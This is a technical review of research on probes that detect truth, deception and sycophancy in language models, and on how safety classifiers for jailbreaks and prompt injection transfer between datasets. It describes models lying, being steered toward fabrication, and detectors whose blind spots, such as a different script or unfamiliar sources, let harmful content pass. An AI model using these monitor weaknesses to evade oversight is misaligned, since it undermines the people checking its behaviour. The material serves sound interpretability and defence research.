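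Probes trained on one of the five types of truth worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The truth probes' results on the three goal-directed tests varied. They were as close to guessing on expectation-inverted lies as on sycophantic ones (about 0.55). Transfer in the other direction was also poor, with the sycophancy probe scoring 0.60 on definitional statements and the expectation-inverted probe averaging about 0.28 on the five truth types. A probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best single-dataset probe.

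The expectation-inverted data are particularly informative because two interpretations of a truth probe predict opposite results on them. A probe that measured factual correctness would rank these examples almost perfectly backwards, since the true statements are labelled as lies, while a probe that measured whether the model was doing what the user expected would rank them correctly. The AUROC of 0.55 is near chance and matches neither prediction. The probes may respond to a mixture of the two properties, or the instruction to play a dishonest person may disrupt the features they use.

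### Why some probes transfer

Ying and colleagues could predict these results from the probe directions, using the weighted comparison mentioned in the previous section, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For two probes with weights a and b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test dataset, so it describes how much they vary in each direction. The superscript T means a is written as a row, so the products give a single number.

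The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test inputs. The numerator of the formula is the covariance between those scores, and the two square roots are their standard deviations.

The ordinary cosine between two probes can differ greatly from the correlation between their scores, because it counts every dimension equally, even one in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, which makes them look nearly opposite, but their scores have a correlation of 0.995 because the second coordinate barely varies. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions at each layer, and Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 200 of them. Even the definitional and empirical probes, which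 transfer almost perfectly, had an ordinary cosine near zero.

The reference probe, trained on the new dataset, separates the classes almost perfectly, so a transferred probe whose scores correlate with the reference probe's scores will also correlate with the labels. Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine.

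*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* derives the relationship. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally large, the scores are normally distributed and the reference probe separates the classes very well, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and Mahalanobis cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

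| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine | Straight-line prediction of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.08 | −0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Both quantities level off at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The last column uses the theoretical slope at the centre of the line, 1/√π (about 0.56).

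When truth is coded +1 and −1, a score with loading λ and error standard deviation σ has s = 2λ/σ. The Mahalanobis cosine is then approximately λ/√(λ² + σ²), which is the correlation between the score and truth.

The relationship held with an R² above 0.93 in every model, layer and subject area tested, while the R² for ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06. R² was lower, at 0.79, when the reference was a difference-of-means probe, which uses the direction between the average activations of the two classes. In simulations, the relationship also weakened when one class was much larger than the other. Calculating the Mahalanobis cosine requires labelled data from the new dataset, which could be used to measure the AUROC directly, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

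Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between ordinary cosine and transfer, and proposed that the angles between probes explain the transfer failures. Small ordinary cosines are weak evidence for this explanation, because they also occur between probes that transfer perfectly. The failures themselves are not in doubt, because the researchers measured them directly.

### What failed transfer and pooled probes can show

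Failed transfer doesn't prove that two datasets involve separate variables, because the probe may have relied on a cue that works in only one of them. Suppose one coordinate of the activations equals truth (+1 or −1) plus an error with a standard deviation of 1, in both datasets A and B. A second coordinate also tracks truth in A, with an error whose standard deviation is only 0.1, but in B it is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe for A will give the second coordinate 100 times the weight of the first. Its AUROC in B will be about 0.51, barely above chance, although the first coordinate alone would give 0.92 in both datasets.

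A pooled probe, one trained on several datasets together, can succeed even when the datasets share no single variable. Suppose that one coordinate tracks factual correctness in a set of statements and is always zero in the sycophancy data, while another tracks whether the model has resisted the user in the sycophancy data and is always zero for the statements. The sum of the two coordinates separates the classes perfectly in both datasets. It also has the same loading and intercept in both, so it would pass the regression test for scalar invariance, even though it combines two unrelated signals.

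Real pooled probes may work this way. Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven of their datasets, and it performed about as well as a probe they made by adding the weights of the seven separate probes. They take this as further evidence that the directions are orthogonal, since overlapping directions should interfere when added. Whether or not that follows, their result shows that a pooled probe can perform well without a shared signal.

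A better test is to leave one dataset out of training. A general measure should still work on the omitted dataset, while a sum of dataset-specific signals would not be expected to. In Azizian and colleagues' data, probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. The best weighted combination of the six separate probes also did substantially worse, even though the researchers chose its weights using labels from the seventh task. A more flexible network with 16 small expert classifiers did no better than an ordinary linear probe trained on the same six tasks. These results are evidence against a general measure that can be learned from those tasks, but they can't rule one out, for the same reason that a single failed transfer can't.

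### Erasing and steering truth directions

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions found this way all worked across the datasets. The accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing several rounds of these shared directions, they trained probes on single datasets. Most of these probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

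This is good evidence that the model holds truth-related information specific to one kind of data. The evidence for general directions is weaker, because each of the five could be a sum of dataset-specific signals. If every dataset had five signals of its own, a researcher could make five pooled directions by adding one signal from each dataset, using a different signal each time.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues erased all the linear information about one type of truth and retrained the probes. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, so they did not depend on the erased information. But they now transferred well to some types and failed completely on others, including some they had transferred to before. Some of the information that had allowed transfer must have been shared by several types, including the erased one. When they fitted a model of overlapping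 signals to these results, it gave the most weight to signals shared by three to six datasets, and little to signals shared by all or confined to one. They describe truth directions as a spectrum from general to specific.

A direction that predicts truth may play no part in producing the model's answers. To test this, Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as two people's names. They measured the change in the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's. Directions specific to one dataset raised the log ratio by 0.05 on average, which is about a 5% increase in the ratio. General directions lowered the log ratio by 0.07.

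If the general direction were the variable the model uses to answer, its effect should have been at least as good as that of the specific directions. However, the test was not neutral, because all the questions were about facts, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be combinations of specific ones and that only the specific ones influence the output, but this remains a conjecture because the effects are so small.

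### Base models and chat models

The position of sycophancy depends on the model's training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, which is called post-training, to make it a helpful chat assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the five truth types (all but the ethical one) and tested them on sycophantic lies in the base and chat versions of the same models.

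| Model | AUROC in base version | AUROC in chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

If the scores are normally distributed, the fall in the 70-billion-parameter model means the gap between honest and sycophantic answers shrank from about 0.9 standard deviations to 0.4. This comparison is across stages of training rather than datasets, and the link between factual truth and sycophancy is not invariant across those stages. A probe validated on a base model could therefore be much less useful after post-training.

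Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but their data show only that the two changes occur together. The effect is also less robust in Qwen models, where it appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights. Even in the base models, factual probes detected sycophancy poorly.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most deception probes are trained on lies the model was told to tell, which are easy to collect but may limit what the probes measure. *Rift* (2026) makes the strongest claim for a common deception signal. It describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, so that models with different internal coordinates can be compared. Probes transferred between families of small models and between ways of eliciting lies, and a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.0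 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. However, all the lies were instructed, so the shared signal could be the model's response to being told to lie.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with spontaneous deception, where the model had a reason to deceive but no instruction to. The directions for the two settings had an ordinary cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, against about 0.01 for random directions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified 98% of instructed cases correctly. Probes trained on instructed deception classified at most 89% of spontaneous cases correctly, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous cases.

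An asymmetry like this is compatible with a shared variable, because the Mahalanobis cosine depends on the covariance of the test data. The same two directions can have a high cosine on one dataset and a lower one on another. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe has to learn something more general, or that noisier labels had a similar effect.

Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly classified 99.5% of honest answers in the spontaneous data but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions, so it must have classified many deceptive answers as honest. Fabrication and omission could look different when they are spontaneous, or spontaneous deception could just score lower on the same scale, and accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

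Steering gave the opposite asymmetry. Luikham added each setting's direction to the activations while the model responded to prompts from the spontaneous setting, and a language model rated the responses for fabrication from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 6 to 85 with the direction from instructed deception, but only to 46 with the spontaneous setting's own direction. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could barely detect spontaneous deception, so a direction can control deception without being a good measure of it.

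### Sixteen types of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, looked for differences between types of instructed deception. They trained a probe for each of 16 types, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery, on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They trained every probe on the same factual sentences under an honest and a deceptive instruction, and changed only the wording of the instructions between types. They left out the last few tokens of each sentence to stop the probes from learning whether the fact was true.

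They then applied all the probes to ten datasets of the model's own responses and calculated the correlations between their scores.

| Cluster of deception types | Average correlation within the cluster |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
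| Counterfeit | (alone) |

These correlations are Mahalanobis cosines, so the first cluster contains six probes that measure nearly the same thing. The table doesn't show that deception is four variables, because the researchers calculated the correlations across all ten datasets together, and probes could agree partly because they all score one dataset higher than another. A factor analysis within each dataset would be needed to test for configural invariance, which means that the same clusters appear in all of them.

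The detection results suggest a mix of shared and type-specific signals. A probe based on a generic instruction to be deceptive averaged an AUROC of 0.69 across the ten datasets, and the best single alternative averaged 0.72. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.80. That figure is inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, and the best of 16 probes would score well partly by luck.

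Two checks suggest that luck doesn't fully explain the results. The probe that Natarajan and colleagues found best on half of a dataset was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. On artificial datasets made for each type, the matching probe ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. But many other probes also did well on several of those datasets. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes probably detect, in part, a shared intention to deceive.

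### Lies about knowledge

The hardest case for a single deception variable comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers produced by four open models. In one of its datasets, researchers ask a model whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. The model lies if it denies knowing an answer it has given correctly before. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained five kinds of probe on other lies and tested them on this dataset in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. All five, including one designed to separate truth from negation, usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies, with AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 at both depths tested. Probes trained on part of the dataset itself reached about 0.95.

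Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to direct fabrications. If so, the probe would have a negative loading on deception here, just as the early-layer city probe has a negative loading on truth. The alternative, which the city example also illustrates, is that the probe has a constant loading on something other than deception.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found a difference in wording between lies and honest answers. In the data from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. Calling every denial a lie gives an AUROC of 0.92 without any access to the model's activations. A probe that responds to denials could therefore have a very high or very low AUROC on this dataset, depending on whether it scores them as lies or as honest answers. A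 probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.11 at layer 20, while one trained the same way at layer 40 had an AUROC of 0.94.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. The layer-40 probe's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.78. Even 0.78 is less impressive than it sounds, because the lies and the honest replies answer different questions. The best few per cent of random directions scored above 0.73 on the same replies, so differences between the questions alone can produce a fairly high AUROC.

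They also tested two directions built without labelled lies. The first was the difference between the model's average activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. This direction averaged 0.90 across five of the benchmark's datasets, but it scored 0.72 on the identical denials, within the range of random directions. For the second, they wrote the same denial into the model's reply after questions it could answer and questions nobody could. This knowledge direction scored 0.79 on the identical denials in Llama and 0.84 in Mistral, both above the random range. It scored just above that range in Qwen and within it in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

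Al Zami and colleagues then added the two directions together. The resulting detector averaged 0.91 across the five datasets and did better than the role-play direction on the identical denials. Although this single linear direction works on several kinds of lie, Al Zami and colleagues know that it combines two signals because they chose them separately. A researcher who had found the same direction by training a pooled probe might well have called it the model's deception variable.

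The study also ran the leave-one-out test needed to evaluate a pooled probe. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.73 on the others. Training on all the datasets except the one being tested raised the average to 0.85, or 0.92 excluding the dataset of lies about knowledge. So in Llama, pooling produced a probe that worked on most kinds of data it had not been trained on, unlike in the question-answering tasks of Azizian and colleagues. But more variety did not always help. Al Zami and colleagues' role-play direction averaged 0.88 when they built it from ten families of questions together, compared with 0.91 from the best single family.

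## Thresholds and dataset cues in safety classifiers

A safety classifier has to decide on each prompt separately, flagging it if its score is above a threshold. The main evidence on truth and deception probes is AUROC, which doesn't measure how many false alarms a fixed threshold would raise on new data. A classifier can also do well across many datasets just by recognizing which dataset each prompt comes from.

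### How a shift in scores multiplies false alarms

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts in dataset A are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful prompts have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. The developers accept false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, so they set the threshold at 2.33. In dataset B, the scores of harmless and harmful prompts all shift up or down by the same amount.

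| Shift in dataset B | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC within B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |

This is a scalar failure. AUROC stays the same because the scores of both classes shift by the same amount. If only the harmless prompts scored one standard deviation higher, the gap between the classes would shrink and AUROC would fall to 0.92.

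When scores shift upward, the false-alarm rate grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies a rate of 5% by about five, a rate of 1% by nine and a rate of 0.1% by eighteen. But a higher rate doesn't prove that the mean score has shifted. At the threshold that originally gave a 1% rate, the rate would also be 9.2% if the scores of harmless prompts kept their mean of 0 but their standard deviation grew to 1.75.

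Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. The false-alarm rate rose to 12–20% for a linear probe and 12–27% for another detector, MTK, depending on the language model. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, MTK's rates would correspond to shifts in the mean score of about 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations. On a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-alarm rates above 5%.

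The thresholds came from only 200 Dolly prompts, so chance could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but most results were higher. Both the linear probe and MTK had also used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and Dolly prompts received lower scores than real users' prompts. A threshold chosen on a familiar source may therefore be too low for prompts from other sources.

Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the linear probe then missed more attacks. Averaged over twelve kinds of attack, its detection rate fell from 95% to 71% on one model, Llama-2, and from 77% to 40% on another, Vicuna. These results don't establish a pure scalar failure, because the attacks came from separate collections. If real users' attacks also score higher than the collected ones, the ranking within their prompts may be as good as before.

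Changing the threshold can't fix some failures. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, studied detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as a calendar entry. At its default threshold, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 3.8% of ordinary harmless text, but it flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs from software tools in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench, both tests for agents. A different threshold could correct those rates. But even when the threshold was set separately for each benchmark to give 1% false alarms, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in the BIPIA benchmark and only 2.1% in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA.

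### Calibration of high-stakes probes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, using GPT-4o's ratings of the stakes as labels. The average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases.

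The probes output probabilities, so the researchers could also check their calibration. If a probe is well calibrated, about 70% of the conversations it scores at 0.7 are high-stakes. On most datasets, the probes underestimated the stakes relative to the judge, GPT-4o.

Calibration was particularly poor on two datasets, MTS Dialog (conversations between doctors and patients) and Mental Health (social media posts). McKenzie and colleagues attribute the MTS Dialog result to the small number of examples at each score level, since the test set had only 86 conversations. On Mental Health, the probes also had a low AUROC compared with language models doing the same task, and they conclude that the probes had probably not learned a robust notion of high stakes for this dataset. Bad labels are a less likely explanation, because human raters agreed with GPT-4o on about 92% of the Mental Health posts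 they checked, compared with 87% across all six datasets.

Poor calibration isn't always a failure of invariance, because calibration also depends on the share of high-stakes cases in a dataset. If a score is equally common among high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, half of the conversations with that score are high-stakes in a balanced dataset, but only 10% are in a dataset where 10% of all conversations are high-stakes, even though the probe responds the same way in both. McKenzie and colleagues balanced all six datasets, so differences in the share of high-stakes cases can't explain why the probe was calibrated worse on some than on others.

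The researchers wanted to send the cases where a probe was least certain to a more expensive language model. A score of 0.5 would normally mark the greatest uncertainty, but because the probes were poorly calibrated, they used the median score instead. The median moves with the scores, so it corrects for a shift without any labels. But it works best when the classes are balanced. If only 5% of conversations were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary low-stakes ones, where the probe may not be uncertain at all.

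A single word can raise a probe's score. One probe rated a message about fetching a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". If one dataset used such words more often in both classes, its scores would tend to be higher in both.

### Recognising the dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a prompt's source is often enough to label it as malicious or harmless. The study combines about 105,000 prompts from 17 sources (18 datasets, two of them merged). Six sources contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six contain both. Based on the sizes and composition of the datasets, a classifier that identified the source perfectly and scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that source would have an AUROC of about 0.97, even if it could not recognize an attack. Using the same activations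 as the study's main probe, a linear classifier identified the correct dataset for 89% of prompts.

Ordinary cross-validation can't detect a classifier that relies on dataset cues, because every source appears in both training and testing. It divides the pooled data at random into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Leave-one-dataset-out testing, as in the studies of truth and deception probes, trains on all the sources but one and tests on the one left out, repeating this for each source. The study used both methods on probes for four language models.

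| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The figures in the last column pool scores from all the omitted sources, so they reflect both poor ranking within a source and differences in score levels between sources. For the Llama probe, the AUROC within the six mixed sources ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. Single-class sources do not account for the whole gap, since the gap still averaged 12.5 percentage points on the mixed sources, excluding one that is 95% malicious.

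A threshold of 0.5 also gave false-alarm rates on the omitted harmless sources that ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17.4% on a collection of Enron business emails. The wide range of best thresholds mentioned earlier is harder to interpret, because the share of malicious prompts affects it too. The best thresholds are those that maximise F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flagged prompts that are malicious. BIPIA's best threshold was 0.01, but 95% of its prompts are malicious, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.98.

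Two other datasets, deepset and jayavibhav, are more informative. The best threshold was also 0.01 for deepset, which is 37% malicious, but 0.73 for jayavibhav, which is 50% malicious. If the scores behaved identically in both, jayavibhav would have the lower best threshold because it has a larger share of malicious prompts. Its best threshold was higher, so the scores must behave differently in the two datasets. Using 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered F1 by 8 points on deepset and by less than 1 point on jayavibhav.

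### Shortcut features

To find out which cues the classifiers used, the study turned to a sparse autoencoder. This is a tool that re-describes activations as a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once and many have a recognisable meaning. The study trained a classifier on these features and measured how far each feature's weight depended on any single dataset:

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

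Here w_j is the weight of feature j when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. For example, if a feature's weight is 2 in the full classifier but drops to 0.4 without the Enron emails, r_j is at most 0.2. The study calls a feature a shortcut if r_j is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 22 in Gemma-3-27B. The count is sensitive to the cutoff. In Llama, it rises from 7 at a cutoff of 0.3 to 28 at 0.7.

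Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, so they mostly helped identify datasets. The other six separated the classes, but only because of the particular mix of datasets. This measure can also flag a legitimate feature. If only one dataset contained a certain kind of attack, a feature that detected it would lose its weight when that dataset was left out.

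Removing all 14 shortcuts only lowered the average AUROC on the mixed sources from 0.867 to 0.866. The study's explanation is that others among the 131,072 features carry the same information. Using AUROC may also have hidden an effect. A feature with the same value throughout an omitted dataset adds the same amount to every score in that dataset, so removing it can correct the threshold without changing the AUROC within the dataset. The study doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

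A broader intervention changed accuracy more, but for the worse. Removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy on omitted sources by an average of 1.75 percentage points, compared with 0.02 for random directions. The effect varied widely between sources. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of injected emails and fell by 34 on a set of injected tool responses. The directions that identify datasets apparently also carry information about attacks, so it would be difficult to remove one without the other.

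### Controls for dataset cues

Leaving whole datasets out of training prevents a classifier from memorising the test sources, but related sources can share cues. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench, both collections of harmful requests, was 71% when the study left out one dataset at a time and 45% when it left out both. *Gate AI* (2026) adds a useful restriction to this kind of test by applying one threshold to all 16 of its benchmarks. Separate thresholds would conceal any shift in scores.

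Another control is to take both classes from one source, so that a classifier can't infer the label from the source. Liu did this by running the same sequence of software tools twice, once normally and once with an attacker's instructions planted in the data. The harmful and harmless outputs had the same format and mostly the same content.

A shared source doesn't remove every cue. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested 14 public safety datasets with a simple classifier based on which words appeared, not their order. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00. A probe could therefore do well on any of these datasets, including one it wasn't trained on, by responding to typical vocabulary.

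Wu and Wei's remedy was to build pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, a user asks which home printer produces passable "twenty pound" notes in one version and "stage money" in the other. Other words can still correlate with the label. In roughly half a million such pairs written by a language model, those with "never" only in the harmful version outnumbered those with it only in the harmless version by 13,896. Editing cut this imbalance by about half.

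These pairs change the variable and keep the form as constant as possible. A researcher can also keep the meaning fixed and change only the form. An invariant measure should then give the same result, and any systematic difference must come from the form.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian allows an unusually clean version of this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without losing information. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian to test the labels that researchers rely on to interpret sparse autoencoder features. A language model usually writes these labels from the texts that activate a feature most strongly. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" should respond to a sentence about an Olympic athlete in either script.

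Karne ran 300 sentences from news, travel and children's educational texts through Gemma-3-27B. For each sentence, Karne tested only features that were active on both the English original and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described content rather than style or language. The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

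| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

The difference between the scripts is within the range of chance at layer 16 but not at layer 53, where the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.23 to 1.48. The comparison with English is less reliable because Karne chose the features partly for being active on the English sentences. This lowers their miss rate in English, an advantage neither Serbian version had.

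In psychometric terms, each feature is like a test item, the sentence's meaning is the variable, and the difference between scripts is differential item functioning. The odds that a feature is active at layer 53 are about 1.54 times as high in Latin as in Cyrillic. Educational testers stop treating a difference as negligible at about this size, but the figure is an average, and some features may differ much more. The miss rate also doesn't show which level of invariance fails. A feature counts as inactive whenever its value is below its own threshold, so the misses could occur because features respond less strongly to meaning in Cyrillic or because their values are lower on any Cyrillic text.

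Most of what the model represents survives the change of script. Averaged over all layers, 73% of the features active on either the Latin or the Cyrillic version of a Serbian sentence were active on both, compared with 63% for an English sentence and its rewording. Karne suggests that features work less well in Cyrillic because the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training. That would fit estimates that about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script, but the study did not test this explanation. It also didn't check whether a related feature takes over when one stops activating. If one does, a monitor built on a single feature would miss content that a probe reading all the activations might still detect.

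## Causal variables inside a model across tasks

Researchers can run interchange interventions on several tasks to see whether one variable has the same causal role in each. These interventions change a model's activations, whereas probes and sparse autoencoder features only read them.

These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with addition. To add 17 and 25, the algorithm adds 7 and 5, writes down 2, carries 1, and adds the carried 1 to the tens, giving 42. If the carry is changed to 0, its value in 30 + 47, the algorithm outputs 32.

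The researcher then makes the same change in a language model. The model first processes 30 + 47 (the source input), and the researcher saves the part of its activations that the alignment map assigns to the carry. The model then processes 17 + 25 (the base input) with the saved part pasted in. The swap succeeds if the model answers 32. An answer of 42 would suggest that the pasted part makes no difference, and an answer of 77 would suggest that it holds the whole answer. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed over many such pairs.

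### Finding the subspace

The carry need not sit in any single unit, as the toy network with two mixed hidden units showed. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in the same 2023 paper as that network, looks for a subspace, meaning a set of directions in activation space. With h_b for the base activation, h_s for the source activation and P for the projection onto the subspace, the swap produces

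h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

h′ matches the source inside the subspace and the base in all perpendicular directions. For example, the base activation could be (2, 1), the source activation (1, −2), and the subspace the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The base's coordinate along this direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the source's is −1. The swap therefore moves the base by −3 along the direction, to (0.2, −1.4), and leaves its perpendicular coordinate at 1.

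DAS starts from random directions and adjusts them to maximize the probability of the predicted answers after swaps on training pairs. The model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs.

DAS reached an IIA of 65% for the carry variable at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 35% in Gemma-2-2B. A swap that did nothing would score about 25%, because roughly three quarters of the test pairs require the answer to change. Mueller and colleagues see only weak evidence of a carry variable in Llama and none in Gemma, although both models often add correctly.

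### Three levels for interventions

Researchers have no agreed scale for how invariant a causal variable is across datasets. The levels below are a proposal, modelled loosely on the psychometric ones.

| Level | Requirement | Nearest psychometric level |
|---|---|---|
| Same graph | One algorithm fits every dataset, each with its own alignment map | Configural |
| Same map | One alignment map works in every dataset | Metric, but weaker |
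| Same values | A value copied from an input in one dataset has the predicted effect in another | Scalar, approximately |

A map can work in two datasets even if the values mean different things in each. The formula for the swap contains only the difference h_s − h_b, so any constant that a dataset adds to all its activations cancels when both inputs come from that dataset, but not when the source comes from a different one.

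Suppose a model stores truth along one direction. In dataset A, the coordinate along this direction equals η, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Dataset B has its own coordinates for true and false statements, and the model answers "true" or "false" there according to which of the two is nearer to the current coordinate. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) if half of the source statements are true.

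| Coordinate in B | Swaps within B | Swaps from A into B |
|---|---|---|
| η | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5η | 100% | 100% |
| η + 1.5 | 100% | 50% |
| −η | 100% | 0% |

All four cases reach the same-map level. With the shifted coordinate, true statements in B lie at 2.5 and false ones at 0.5. A "true" value copied from A lies at 1, so the model treats it as false. With the reversed coordinate, the model swaps true and false for every value copied from A.

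Subtracting each dataset's average coordinate before the swap fixes the shifted case but not the reversed one, so it can help distinguish them. The weaker loading, 0.5η, passes even the same-values test because IIA, unlike the log odds, depends only on the final answer.

The same-values test also needs datasets whose variables can take the same values. The value "true" can transfer from statements about cities to arithmetic, but a question about a city in a story can't be answered from a piece of computer code.

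### Requests and contexts

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) applied one algorithm to an unusually wide range of tasks. Its collection, ORION, has 15 tasks in six areas, including questions about stories, translation, factual recall and Python code. Every prompt combines a request, such as "What is the city of the story?", with a context, such as the story. The algorithm works out the request and then uses it to look up the answer in the context. The results come from 18 models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, that are now several generations old.

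For each pair of prompts, Variengien and Winsor copied the whole activation at the last token from one prompt (the source) into the other (the base), one layer at a time. When Pythia-2.8b answered questions about stories, copying at an early layer changed nothing, and copying at a late layer made the model give the source prompt's answer. Copying around layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the source prompt's question using the base prompt's story. For instance, when the source prompt asked for the city and the base prompt asked for the character's name, the model gave the city in the base story.

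They tested all 106 combinations of model and task in which the model's accuracy was above 70%. In 98 of them, the predicted answer kept at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gave to correct answers. This figure uses the best layer for each combination, which biases it somewhat upward.

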